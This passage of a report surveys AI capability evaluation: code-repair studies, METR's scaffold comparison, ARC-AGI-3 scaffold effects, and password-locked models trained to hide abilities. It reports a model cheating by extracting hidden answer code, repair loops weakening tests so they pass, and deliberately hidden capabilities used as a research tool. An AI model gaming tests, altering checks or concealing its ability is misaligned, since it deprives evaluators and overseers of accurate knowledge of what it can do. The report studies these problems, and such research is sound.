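| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test results | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the error first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, repair with test results scores 12.2 points higher than no retries but 6.1 points lower than resampling.

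After seeing their failed program, the models wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% after resampling. Verma calls this anchoring. The failed program seems to have much the same effect as the buggy examples that lowered Codex's scores, except that here the model wrote the buggy code itself. Adding correct solutions to other problems made no measurable difference, which suggests that prompt length alone was not the cause.

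The two studies disagree about the value of the test results. Verma found no measurable benefit over simply telling the model that its program was wrong. İşcan found a benefit, but it looks less secure outside the main sample. In 60 other units, the placebo did slightly better than the test results, coming out ahead in three of the four units where the outcomes differed. In a later test on 69 units where the model had come close to a solution, the test results were ahead by only one unit.

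### Why larger models may benefit more

Small models may lose more from seeing their failed programs because those programs are worse. Across two model families, Verma found that showing the failed program hurt models less when their first attempts were better. A DeepSeek model that solved 20% of the problems at first lost 13.8 points compared with resampling, while the 7B Qwen model, which solved 71%, lost 1.9. İşcan's models were smaller still, and the 290 units included only problems that they had already failed eight times. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a large model would do on problems that it nearly solves.

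Adnan and Kuhn tested models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They first gave each model one attempt and up to five repairs, and kept the problems where the last program still gave a wrong answer. They then allowed six more programs for each problem. These were either six fresh ones or a new repair loop in which the failed program carried comments showing the real values of its variables. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, the results were:

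| Model size | Problems still unsolved | Solved with six fresh programs | Solved with recorded values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 320 | 26% | 29% |
| 14B | 258 | 25% | 33% |
| 32B | 222 | 20% | 28% |
| 72B | 214 | 16% | 27% |

Starting again became less useful as the models grew, probably because larger models left only harder problems unsolved. Repair with recorded values was less affected, so its advantage over starting again grew from 3 percentage points to 11. The values also reduced how often a repair repeated the same program, from 28% to 8%.

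In the second column of results, six fresh programs per problem solved 22% of the problems overall, though the ordinary repair loop had failed on every one with the same number of programs. The comparison favors fresh programs because the researchers selected problems that ordinary repair had failed to solve, but it does show that a failed repair loop is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem.

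On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, writing new programs solved 29 of the 449 remaining problems and repairing programs with recorded values solved 22, a difference that could be due to chance. Some tests were hidden, so the software had no failing input to trace, but the recorded values didn't help on the visible tests either. An accurate record of a program's steps doesn't reveal the right method if the program uses the wrong one.

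None of these comparisons includes a leading model of late 2026. The closest evidence on newer models comes from Kadam, who tested ten techniques for improving code quality on four models, giving each technique the same number of calls. One was self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own work. On contests held after the models' training data ended, no technique clearly changed the share of correct programs. But most techniques aimed to make code more readable, faster or more secure, so this is only indirect evidence about repair from failed tests.

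### Tests that the model writes itself

Someone who asks a model for a new program often has no tests. The model can write its own, but repair then depends on how good those tests are. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) describes two ways they can fail. A test may use an input that doesn't expose the bug, so the repair loop stops with a wrong program. Or it may expect the wrong output, so the model tries to fix code that was already right.

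In the example about prime numbers, a model that treats 1 as prime might write the test `is_prime(1) == True`. Its faulty program would pass, but a correct one would fail, and the loop would prompt the model to change it. The program and the test are likely to share a mistake because the same model wrote both.

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) compared repairs using tests that models wrote themselves with repairs using the benchmarks' own tests. Scores rose significantly over successive repairs with the benchmarks' tests. According to Arimbur, a 7-billion-parameter model gained little on HumanEval or did worse when it used self-written tests. A high score from repeated repairs using the benchmark's tests may therefore overstate what a user without tests would get.

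A repair loop may also change the tests. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that a failed assertion can mean the test is wrong rather than the program, and describes a "self-repair trap" in which repeated repair favours assertions that are easier to pass. If the model can edit both the program and its tests, more passing tests don't necessarily mean better code.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

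To find out whether error messages help, a tester should keep everything else the same for repair and resampling:

- Both methods should start with the same model, the same problems and the same failed programs. Otherwise, one may have an easier set of failures to fix.
- Both should have the same budget and stop as soon as a program passes the visible tests. The budget should count explanations and the tokens in the prompt as well as the programs.
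- Both should use the same temperature, or the tester should find the best temperature for each method on separate problems.
- The same software should extract and run the code, and the tester should check that it doesn't mistake the model's reasoning for part of the program.
- Hidden tests should decide the score. Neither method should use them to choose a program or decide when to stop.

The choice of scoring tests can change the result. In İşcan's study, resampling beat code plus facts by 42 units to 35 on the public tests alone, but the two tied at 26 once the hidden tests counted.

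Testing whether the content of the feedback matters also requires a placebo, such as general advice in the same layout. Results also depend on the type of feedback and the programming language. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) found that test results were the most useful kind of feedback in Python but did not differ significantly from simple feedback in a small Java experiment.

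İşcan's study meets most of these conditions, but it gave each arm the same number of programs rather than the same number of tokens. The prompts with code and facts were more than three times as long as the resampling prompts, so an equal token budget would have allowed more fresh attempts. Testers who only want to know whether a model can solve a problem don't need to separate the effects. They can use both methods and count any program that passes good hidden tests, as long as they report the total number of attempts and the feedback the model received along with the score.

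## METR's test of whether commercial coding tools raise a model's measured ability

METR is a nonprofit organisation that estimates how long a task can get before an AI model usually fails at it. It makes most of these estimates with two of its own scaffolds. Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, so critics suspected that METR was understating what models could do. (This Codex is an agent, not the 2021 model.) In February 2026, METR compared its scaffolds with the commercial tools and found no clear difference.

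### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the measure, partly to compare models of vastly different ability. The time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

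METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For tasks without reliable times, it mostly relies on expert estimates.
2. Staff try the model on a small development set, choose a scaffold and fix faults that have nothing to do with the model's ability.
3. The agent attempts each task in a larger test set six times, within limits on tokens and time.
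4. Software and human reviewers look for cheating, and staff check whether the model had enough tokens.
5. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

The curve is logistic, or S-shaped. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the model's time horizon, it can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model should solve 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Like the HumanEval scores, these percentages are averages over uneven results. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

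The estimates are also imprecise. METR's January 2026 test set has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Using this set, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (95% confidence interval 170 to 729) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (117 to 480). In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

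### Four scaffolds

ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. To debug a crashing program, it might run the program, read the error, open a file, edit it and run the program again.

Triframe adds three stages before every action:

1. An advisor, which is a separate call to the model, suggests a strategy.
2. Several actors propose possible actions in parallel.
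3. Several raters compare the proposals, and the software carries out only the one with the highest rating.

With the crashing program, one actor might propose editing the code immediately and another might propose printing some values first. The raters have to choose between these actions before either has run, so Triframe depends on how well the model can judge its own suggestions.

Codex is a loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also has one main loop, but the model can start extra agents at any point to search the code or plan the next steps. Both tools give the model much more elaborate instructions than METR's scaffolds do, such as to keep a to-do list on long tasks. OpenAI has optimised Codex for its own models, and Anthropic has done the same with Claude Code. METR first developed Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview, but hasn't optimised either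 of its scaffolds specifically for one company's models.

### The February 2026 comparison

METR had already tested Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Preliminary results suggested that each was the better of METR's two scaffolds for that model. METR then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, compared the scores with the earlier ones, and used bootstrapping to judge whether any difference could be due to chance.

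A bootstrap sample simulates a repeat of the experiment by reusing its results. Software draws groups of related tasks at random, then tasks within each group, then runs of each task. It can draw the same item more than once, so some results appear several times and others not at all. Fitting the curve to each sample gives a slightly different time horizon, and the spread over many samples shows how much the estimate depends on the particular tasks and runs.

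Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The second result leans towards Triframe, but neither difference is statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires a figure below 2.5% or above 97.5%.

These percentages don't show how large a difference might be. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 14.5% means that Triframe led Codex by about 1.06 standard errors, and the data are compatible with values about two standard errors to either side of that. If one standard error is half a doubling of the time horizon, which is about the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 alone, Claude Code's time horizon could be anywhere from half to twice ReAct's, and Codex's could be up to about 1.4 times Triframe's. METR notes that models' results are correlated, which makes comparisons somewhat more precise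 than single estimates, so the true uncertainty may be smaller. The test is still better at ruling out a huge advantage than a modest one, and it doesn't show that the scaffolds are equally good.

Comparing scores task by task can reveal effects that a comparison of time horizons would miss. When METR moved its tests to new software, it found that GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 had scored significantly higher on the same tasks with the old software and its scaffold. Yet the two time horizons for o3, 94 and 78 minutes, had confidence intervals that overlapped almost completely. METR took the difference in scores as reasonable evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, though the gap nearly disappeared on the larger January test set.

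### Token budgets, scoring faults and wasted effort

METR checked whether too small a token budget had lowered the commercial tools' scores. Each model had the same budget in both scaffolds: 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR plotted how each agent would have scored with smaller budgets, counting unfinished runs as failures. With Claude Code, the score for Opus 4.5 had not clearly levelled off by the end of the budget, so METR ran the test again with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

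METR also read transcripts from tasks where a commercial tool had done much worse than the default scaffold. In some cases, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored those runs. Because METR looked for faults where the commercial tools had done worse, any bias from this check would have favoured those tools.

Other failures came from the agents' own behaviour. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by addressing a user who didn't exist, with offers like "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Another task limited the number of queries to a function, and in several runs Opus 4.5 used most of them through a script that never printed the results.

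METR notes that people mostly use these tools interactively and often check the work, whereas its test agents work alone. A person could have told Opus 4.5 to try another approach. The null result therefore applies to unattended work, and a programmer may get more out of Claude Code than the test suggests. METR also thinks that telling the models not to give up early could moderately improve their scores. GPT-5-Codex, a related model, might use Codex better than GPT-5 did, but METR doubts that switching to it would more than double the time horizon.

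### Comparisons on other models

In earlier trials, METR had seen no major improvement from using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, or Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It expected to keep making such comparisons as new models came out, but its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol used ReAct and did not include one.

A scaffold could also affect a score through its prompts, which METR believes can influence how often a model cheats. In that evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with ReAct, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and considered neither figure reliable.

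The best evidence on newer models comes from *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026), which compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own agent software with a neutral scaffold called deepagents. Each model attempted 80 tasks twice with its developer's software and twice with deepagents. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% with Anthropic's software and 50.0% with deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% with OpenAI's software and 54.4% with deepagents. The 95% interval for the difference (developer's software minus deepagents) ran from −10.0 to +7.5 percentage points for Opus 4.8 and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5, so moderate effects are still possible here too.

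An average difference near zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. On tasks from real code projects, Opus 4.8 scored 9 points lower with Anthropic's software than with deepagents, but on programming-contest problems it scored almost 24 points higher. Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest problems, so the pattern needs a new test.

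Scaffolds may differ more in token use than in success rate. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's success rate differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

### A scaffold that lowered scores

A scaffold can also make a task harder. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) asked models to write missing methods (functions that belong to a class) in Django, a web framework. Without a scaffold, the prompt contained the source file and a description of the method, and the model answered once. With SWE-agent, a scaffold for working on code projects, the prompt contained the description and the file's location but not its contents,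 and the model had ten steps to find what it needed, write the method and submit it.

The study used two ordinary Qwen models and two versions that other researchers had trained further on records of agents fixing software. The table gives the percentage of methods that passed their tests:

| Model | SWE-agent, ten steps | No scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.0 | 52.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 24.5 | 5.9 |
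| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 8.6 | 64.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 39.6 | 66.6 |

Three of the four models did much better without the scaffold. The exception, SWE-agent-LM-7B, often put its answer in a format meant for agent software. The scoring program couldn't read that format, so the model's 5.9% score is a poor measure of how well it could write the methods.

Shibaev and colleagues then gave SWE-agent-LM-32B 75 steps. Its score rose to 63.5%, nearly matching its score without the scaffold, which suggests that it had mostly been running out of steps. These are small models by current standards, and the scaffold made them look up a file that the other prompt included. But a tester who used only the ten-step version would have concluded that the ordinary 7B model couldn't do the task at all, when it could do more than half of it.

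### The dispute over unused ability

Researchers disagree about how much undiscovered ability existing models have. Some expect better prompts and scaffolds to reveal much more. They argue that people discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities only after its release, and that companies now move on to the next model before they have explored the current one. If they are right, a model could pass a safety test and later prove far more capable than it appeared in the test.

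Others think scaffolds have little left to add on tasks like METR's, because developers already use reinforcement learning to train models on coding problems with checkable answers, which should bring out most of the easily reached ability. They say METR once worked hard to improve its own scaffolds and gained less than it would have by waiting six months for better models. They also say Claude Opus 4 scored about 67% on SWE-bench, the test made of real software bugs, with little more than a command line, and 74% with a stronger setup. That gap is much smaller than the 29 points between a simple scaffold and the best public one for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

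The February comparison and the results from Arjmandi and Golev support the sceptics, as does the pace of progress. In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a new scaffold would have to multiply a model's time horizon by about 2.6 to match six months of progress. METR's results make it unlikely that Claude Code or Codex did that.

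The evidence for large unused ability comes mainly from tests that began with a much more restrictive setup than METR's. GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck rose from 6.2% to 98.8% when it could use a command line and write its own tools, and changing two settings tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. ReAct and Triframe already let a model run commands and respond to the results, so a commercial tool has less to add. The Brainfuck results fit this explanation, since GPT-5.4 did about equally well in two different coding tools.

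However, comparing today's scaffolds can't show what a better one might achieve in three years. A more direct test would be to give an older model the best current scaffold and see whether it could match a newer model. CodeAdapt came close to such a test. Three ordinary models using it outscored their reasoning counterparts, although the reasoning models had neither Python nor solved examples.

The disagreement between the two sides is also partly about what counts as bringing out an ability. The success of reasoning models suggested that earlier models had potential that further training could bring out. If further training counts, some of the improvement from waiting for the next model is evidence of unused ability in the last one.

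Some sceptics also accept that the gap may be larger on messy tasks without clear answers, such as running a small business, where developers have probably done less training and built fewer good scaffolds. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, so its null result is weak evidence about work of that kind.

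## ARC-AGI-3 in 2026: two settings that tripled a score

METR found no clear gain from switching to commercial scaffolds, but a scaffold can make a model perform worse by discarding what it has worked out. In July 2026, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games by changing two settings that control what the model retains.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests for AI, released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Models receive the grid as text.

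Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level of each game is easy and shows how the controls work. Later levels require the player to combine what they have learned so far, so a player who forgets the early levels is at a disadvantage.

The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept only games that at least two of them had finished. This is the basis for its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games, which doesn't mean that a typical person finishes all of them. The best AI model at the time of release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

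ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for official tests of commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. Scores on different sets aren't comparable, and ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones, but in its current testing policy ARC Prize says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones.

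### A score for efficiency

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, as well as on how many levels the player finishes. If a typical successful human tester finished a level in h actions and the model finished it in a actions, the model's score for that level is:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Thinking and tool use don't count as actions.

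Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, the score is:

game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The foundation also caps each game's score at the weighted share of levels that the model finished, so that efficiency on a few levels can't make up for missing the rest. In a game with five levels, a model that finishes only the first three, as efficiently as the human, gets 6/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions as the human, it gets 10%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

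A low score can therefore come from getting stuck or from wasting moves. A model could triple its score without finishing any more levels if it used about 42% fewer actions on the ones it finished.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol could remember

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in the official test. This puzzled OpenAI, since the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the scaffold.

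GPT-5.6 Sol writes out private reasoning before it replies. The official scaffold threw this reasoning away after every action. The model could still see its past moves and any brief notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them. Suppose it had worked out that one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and planned to turn the bucket twice and then dip it. After the first turn, it would lose the plan unless it had written it in its reply.

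The scaffold also cut the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most about 42 grids. In one public game, people take about 50 actions to finish the sixth level. The scaffold could therefore cut the start of a level before the model finished it, and it would already have cut the introductory level.

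The model could work around this by writing notes in its replies. In the official prompt, it was told that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn, and a later version, mentioned in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, contained a more explicit invitation to pass on useful context. But the model had to decide at each turn what it would need later.

### OpenAI's experiment

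OpenAI reran the public games with two features it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private thinking in the conversation from one action to the next. Compaction replaces a long history with a summary instead of deleting the oldest part. The history limit was also 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters, but OpenAI says this made little difference because nearly all the text was grids, which take about one token per character.

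On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% with the official scaffold to 38.3% with the two settings, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI says the model used fewer tokens because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch at every turn. GPT-5.6 Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

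OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records of human play that the average tester would score 48%. This is far below 100% because many testers left levels unfinished or needed more actions than the human baseline. By this estimate, the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from about a quarter of the average tester's to about four-fifths.

The right baseline for the 38.3% is the 13.3%, because the model and the games were the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* makes two unsound comparisons. It compares the 38.3% with the 7.8%, which comes from different games, and ranks the 38.3% above Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2%.

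OpenAI had an interest in the result, which made its own model look better. Its post ends by recommending OpenAI's newer programming interface to developers and asking people who compare models to rely on tests with these settings. The games were also public, so the model might have seen some of them in training, although that would have helped it with either scaffold. OpenAI changed both settings together in its published scores, so they don't show how much each setting contributed.

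### A diagnosis that blamed the model

Earlier in 2026, the foundation had studied 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures. The models identified what an action did but didn't infer a general rule from it, mistook the game for one from their training data, or finished a level without learning how the game worked.

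In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by the fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by the sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two. GPT-5.5 kept switching between guesses about what kind of game it was playing, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

The foundation treated these as weaknesses in the models' reasoning. But a model without access to its earlier reasons for rejecting Tetris may well consider it again, so lost memory could have caused some of this behaviour. Replays from a single scaffold can't distinguish between the two explanations. OpenAI says the foundation's analysis prompted its own investigation. However, the July experiment used GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't show how much GPT-5.5 would have gained.

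### The case for one plain scaffold

The foundation used such a bare scaffold because it wants the official leaderboard to show how well models handle problems that nobody has prepared them for, as a person does on their first visit to its testing centre. If each developer can bring its own software, the score also measures how much work people put into that software.

To show how far this can go, the foundation released a scaffold that replays human moves. It scores 100% on the public games but would be useless on any other game.

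*ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of more serious scaffolds, which hired researchers built for three of the public games. The scaffolds were then tried on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special scaffold and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. The paper concludes that a scaffold's success on the games it was built for doesn't carry over to others.

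The 97.1% is also evidence that the official score understated the model's ability, though. It shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and play well at least one game that it had failed completely. The Duke scaffold also addressed much the same problem that OpenAI later found, by letting the model search and process its action history with Python instead of relying on a limited window. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most scores are self-reported, lists an agent by the same team at 50.2% on the public games, which is too high for a method that works only on the three games the team started with.

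The comparison with a human visitor can also support OpenAI's side. The human testers had no special tools, but they could remember what they were thinking one move earlier.

A shared scaffold may also put some models at a disadvantage. If one company's interface keeps a model's reasoning and another's drops it, the same requests test the models under different conditions. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether this happened here, because the foundation may have used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

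### The foundation's reply

François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, largely accepted OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he allows general settings that any customer can use, but not scaffolds built for the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

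In September, the foundation tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. Its Standard scaffold lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the semi-private games, in percent:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
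| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's own experiment, because the foundation ran the tests itself on games it doesn't publish. At maximum effort, the adapter raised the score by 36 percentage points and lowered the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000.

Reasoning effort changed the score by as much as 45 points with the Standard scaffold, but hardly mattered with the adapter. With effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 61 points. Much of that gain may therefore come from compaction or some other difference in how the two scaffolds handle the history.

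Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first figure came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard scaffold. With the Standard scaffold for both models, the score still rose by a very large amount, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

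ARC Prize now reports both conditions under separate labels because they measure different things. The Standard scaffold compares models through one minimal interface, and the foundation still believes a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with it. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

### Scores in December 2026

By December 2026, the best models scored at or near 100% on the official leaderboard. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't identify the scaffold used for each score.

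Scores on the Standard scaffold still differ widely between models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%. With a provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5%. These figures come from a news report rather than the foundation's own tables, but the gap between the OpenAI model's two scores is in line with the foundation's September results.

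The scores also suggest that writing useful notes is a separate ability, and that models are getting better at it. Newer models do much better with the Standard scaffold, which would have no obvious explanation if the scaffold measured only how much a model's performance drops without its memory.

### Revealing an ability or supplying it

Other teams have got near-perfect scores from models that did badly in the official test. In Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a scaffold called Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. This gives three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 public games:

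| Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

Zeng and colleagues reported the last figure themselves, and the foundation has not verified it. When a game scored below 80, they ran it again at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. This gives Schema an advantage over a single run, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 57 points.

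None of these scaffolds changed the model's weights, but they don't all support the same conclusion about the model, because a scaffold can restore conditions the model had in training, add general tools, or supply knowledge of the task.

According to OpenAI, its models are trained to work with their earlier reasoning in view and with summaries of long conversations, and they work the same way in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI's two settings restored these conditions without adding any information about the games. The model wrote all of the retained reasoning and made its own discoveries while playing. The rise from 13.3% to 38.3% is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the official scaffold understated its ability.

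General tools, such as a command line or a place to save files, don't contain answers either, but they can change what the task requires. A model with Python can build a copy of a game and try thousands of moves in it. Only moves in the real game count as actions, so this planning doesn't add to the model's total. As with the agents that generated Brainfuck from Python, the result reflects what the model and its tools can do together.

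In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the makers of the Strands Agents software gave Claude Opus 5 a command line, text search and files. The model wrote 734 scripts across 25 games, the same number as in the public set, and scored 99.95%. The post compares this with Opus 5's official score of 30.16%, but that score comes from other games, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the tools.

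ARC Prize also gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find a route, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had no code interpreter or notepad.

Access to tools doesn't guarantee a high score. The foundation adapted OpenClaw, a general agent scaffold, to the games with memory and code execution, and it scored 5.2% on the public set, according to the ARC Prize community list. Continual Harness, which lets a model save memories, write reusable skills and improve its own prompt (Karten, *Continual Harness*), scored 20.5%. The two entries may use different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect.

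Success is the weakest evidence of a model's ability when the model was given knowledge of the task, because the credit may be due to whoever supplied that knowledge. The scaffold that replays human moves is an extreme case, since almost any model could score 100% with it. The 2026 STaD study gives less help, adding intermediate steps of the solution to the problem. If a model then succeeds, it can evidently do the remaining steps, but it might not have found the ones it was given. This helps locate a weakness, but the higher score doesn't measure what the model can do alone.

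Schema falls between general tools and supplied knowledge. It contains no rules for any particular game, so the model has to discover them by playing. But people had this kind of game in mind when they designed its method of turning observations into a program and testing it. Under Chollet's rule, that would probably keep it off the official leaderboard. The Strands scaffold is also less neutral than its list of tools suggests, because it follows a design from researchers who had worked on ARC-AGI-3 before its release.

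A fair test of such a scaffold would use games that its designers had never seen, and preferably other kinds of task. If the scaffold helped there too, it would be harder to argue that the designers had supplied the answers. Running it on a much weaker model would also help show how much the scaffold contributed to the score.

Two general settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by 25 percentage points, so its elicitation gap there was at least that large. Including the gain from Schema would raise the gap to 82 points. Whether the other 57 points count as the model's ability depends on how much of a good method a scaffold may supply before it changes what the test measures.

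## Models with a known hidden ability: does prompting find it?

The ARC-AGI-3 results don't show how well GPT-5.6 Sol could play under the best possible conditions, so nobody can say how much of its ability a given scaffold missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to hide an ability, so that they know it is there and can check which methods find it. In these experiments, prompting often failed where fine-tuning on a few good examples, or even one, succeeded.

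### How a password lock works

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the method. A password-locked model performs normally when its prompt contains a password and imitates a much weaker model when it doesn't. For code writing, they made one like this:

1. They fine-tuned a strong model on programming problems and collected its answers.
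2. They trained a much smaller model to imitate those answers, so that it at least attempted the problems, and collected its mostly poor answers.
3. They took a fresh copy of the strong model and trained it on both sets, adding the password to the prompts that went with good answers.

If x is a problem, the training data for the last step is:

D = {(x, weak(x))} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong(x))}

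The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" It contains nothing that helps solve a problem, so any improvement it causes must come from what the model can already do. Most of the prompts paired with poor answers contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that the model would learn to respond only to the right one.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the ability itself, for example by including a French–English dictionary with a request to translate French words. Chen and colleagues' 2021 definition was broader, since it also counted abilities that a little fine-tuning brings out.

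The score with the password gives testers a known target. They can measure any other method by the share of the gap it recovers:

R = (score with the method − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a model solves 10% of problems without the password, 45% with it and 38% after some other treatment, the treatment has recovered 28 of the 35 missing percentage points, or 80%.

### Unlocking a model that writes code

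For the code-writing test, Greenblatt and colleagues locked a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model so that it imitated Pythia, an older 1-billion-parameter model. They used 3,837 APPS and MBPP problems that GPT-4 could solve, rewritten for C++. To unlock the model, they fine-tuned it on GPT-4's solutions to other problems, without using the password.

A handful of solutions was enough to recover most of the gap, and 512 worked little better than four. They did the same with three other tasks:

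| Task | Locked model | Problems | Result of fine-tuning on good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | 3,837 | Near the password score after a few examples |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek Math 7B | 12,500 | Near the password score after a few examples |
| Explaining bugs in code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | 3,726 | Large gain from a few examples, but well below the password score |
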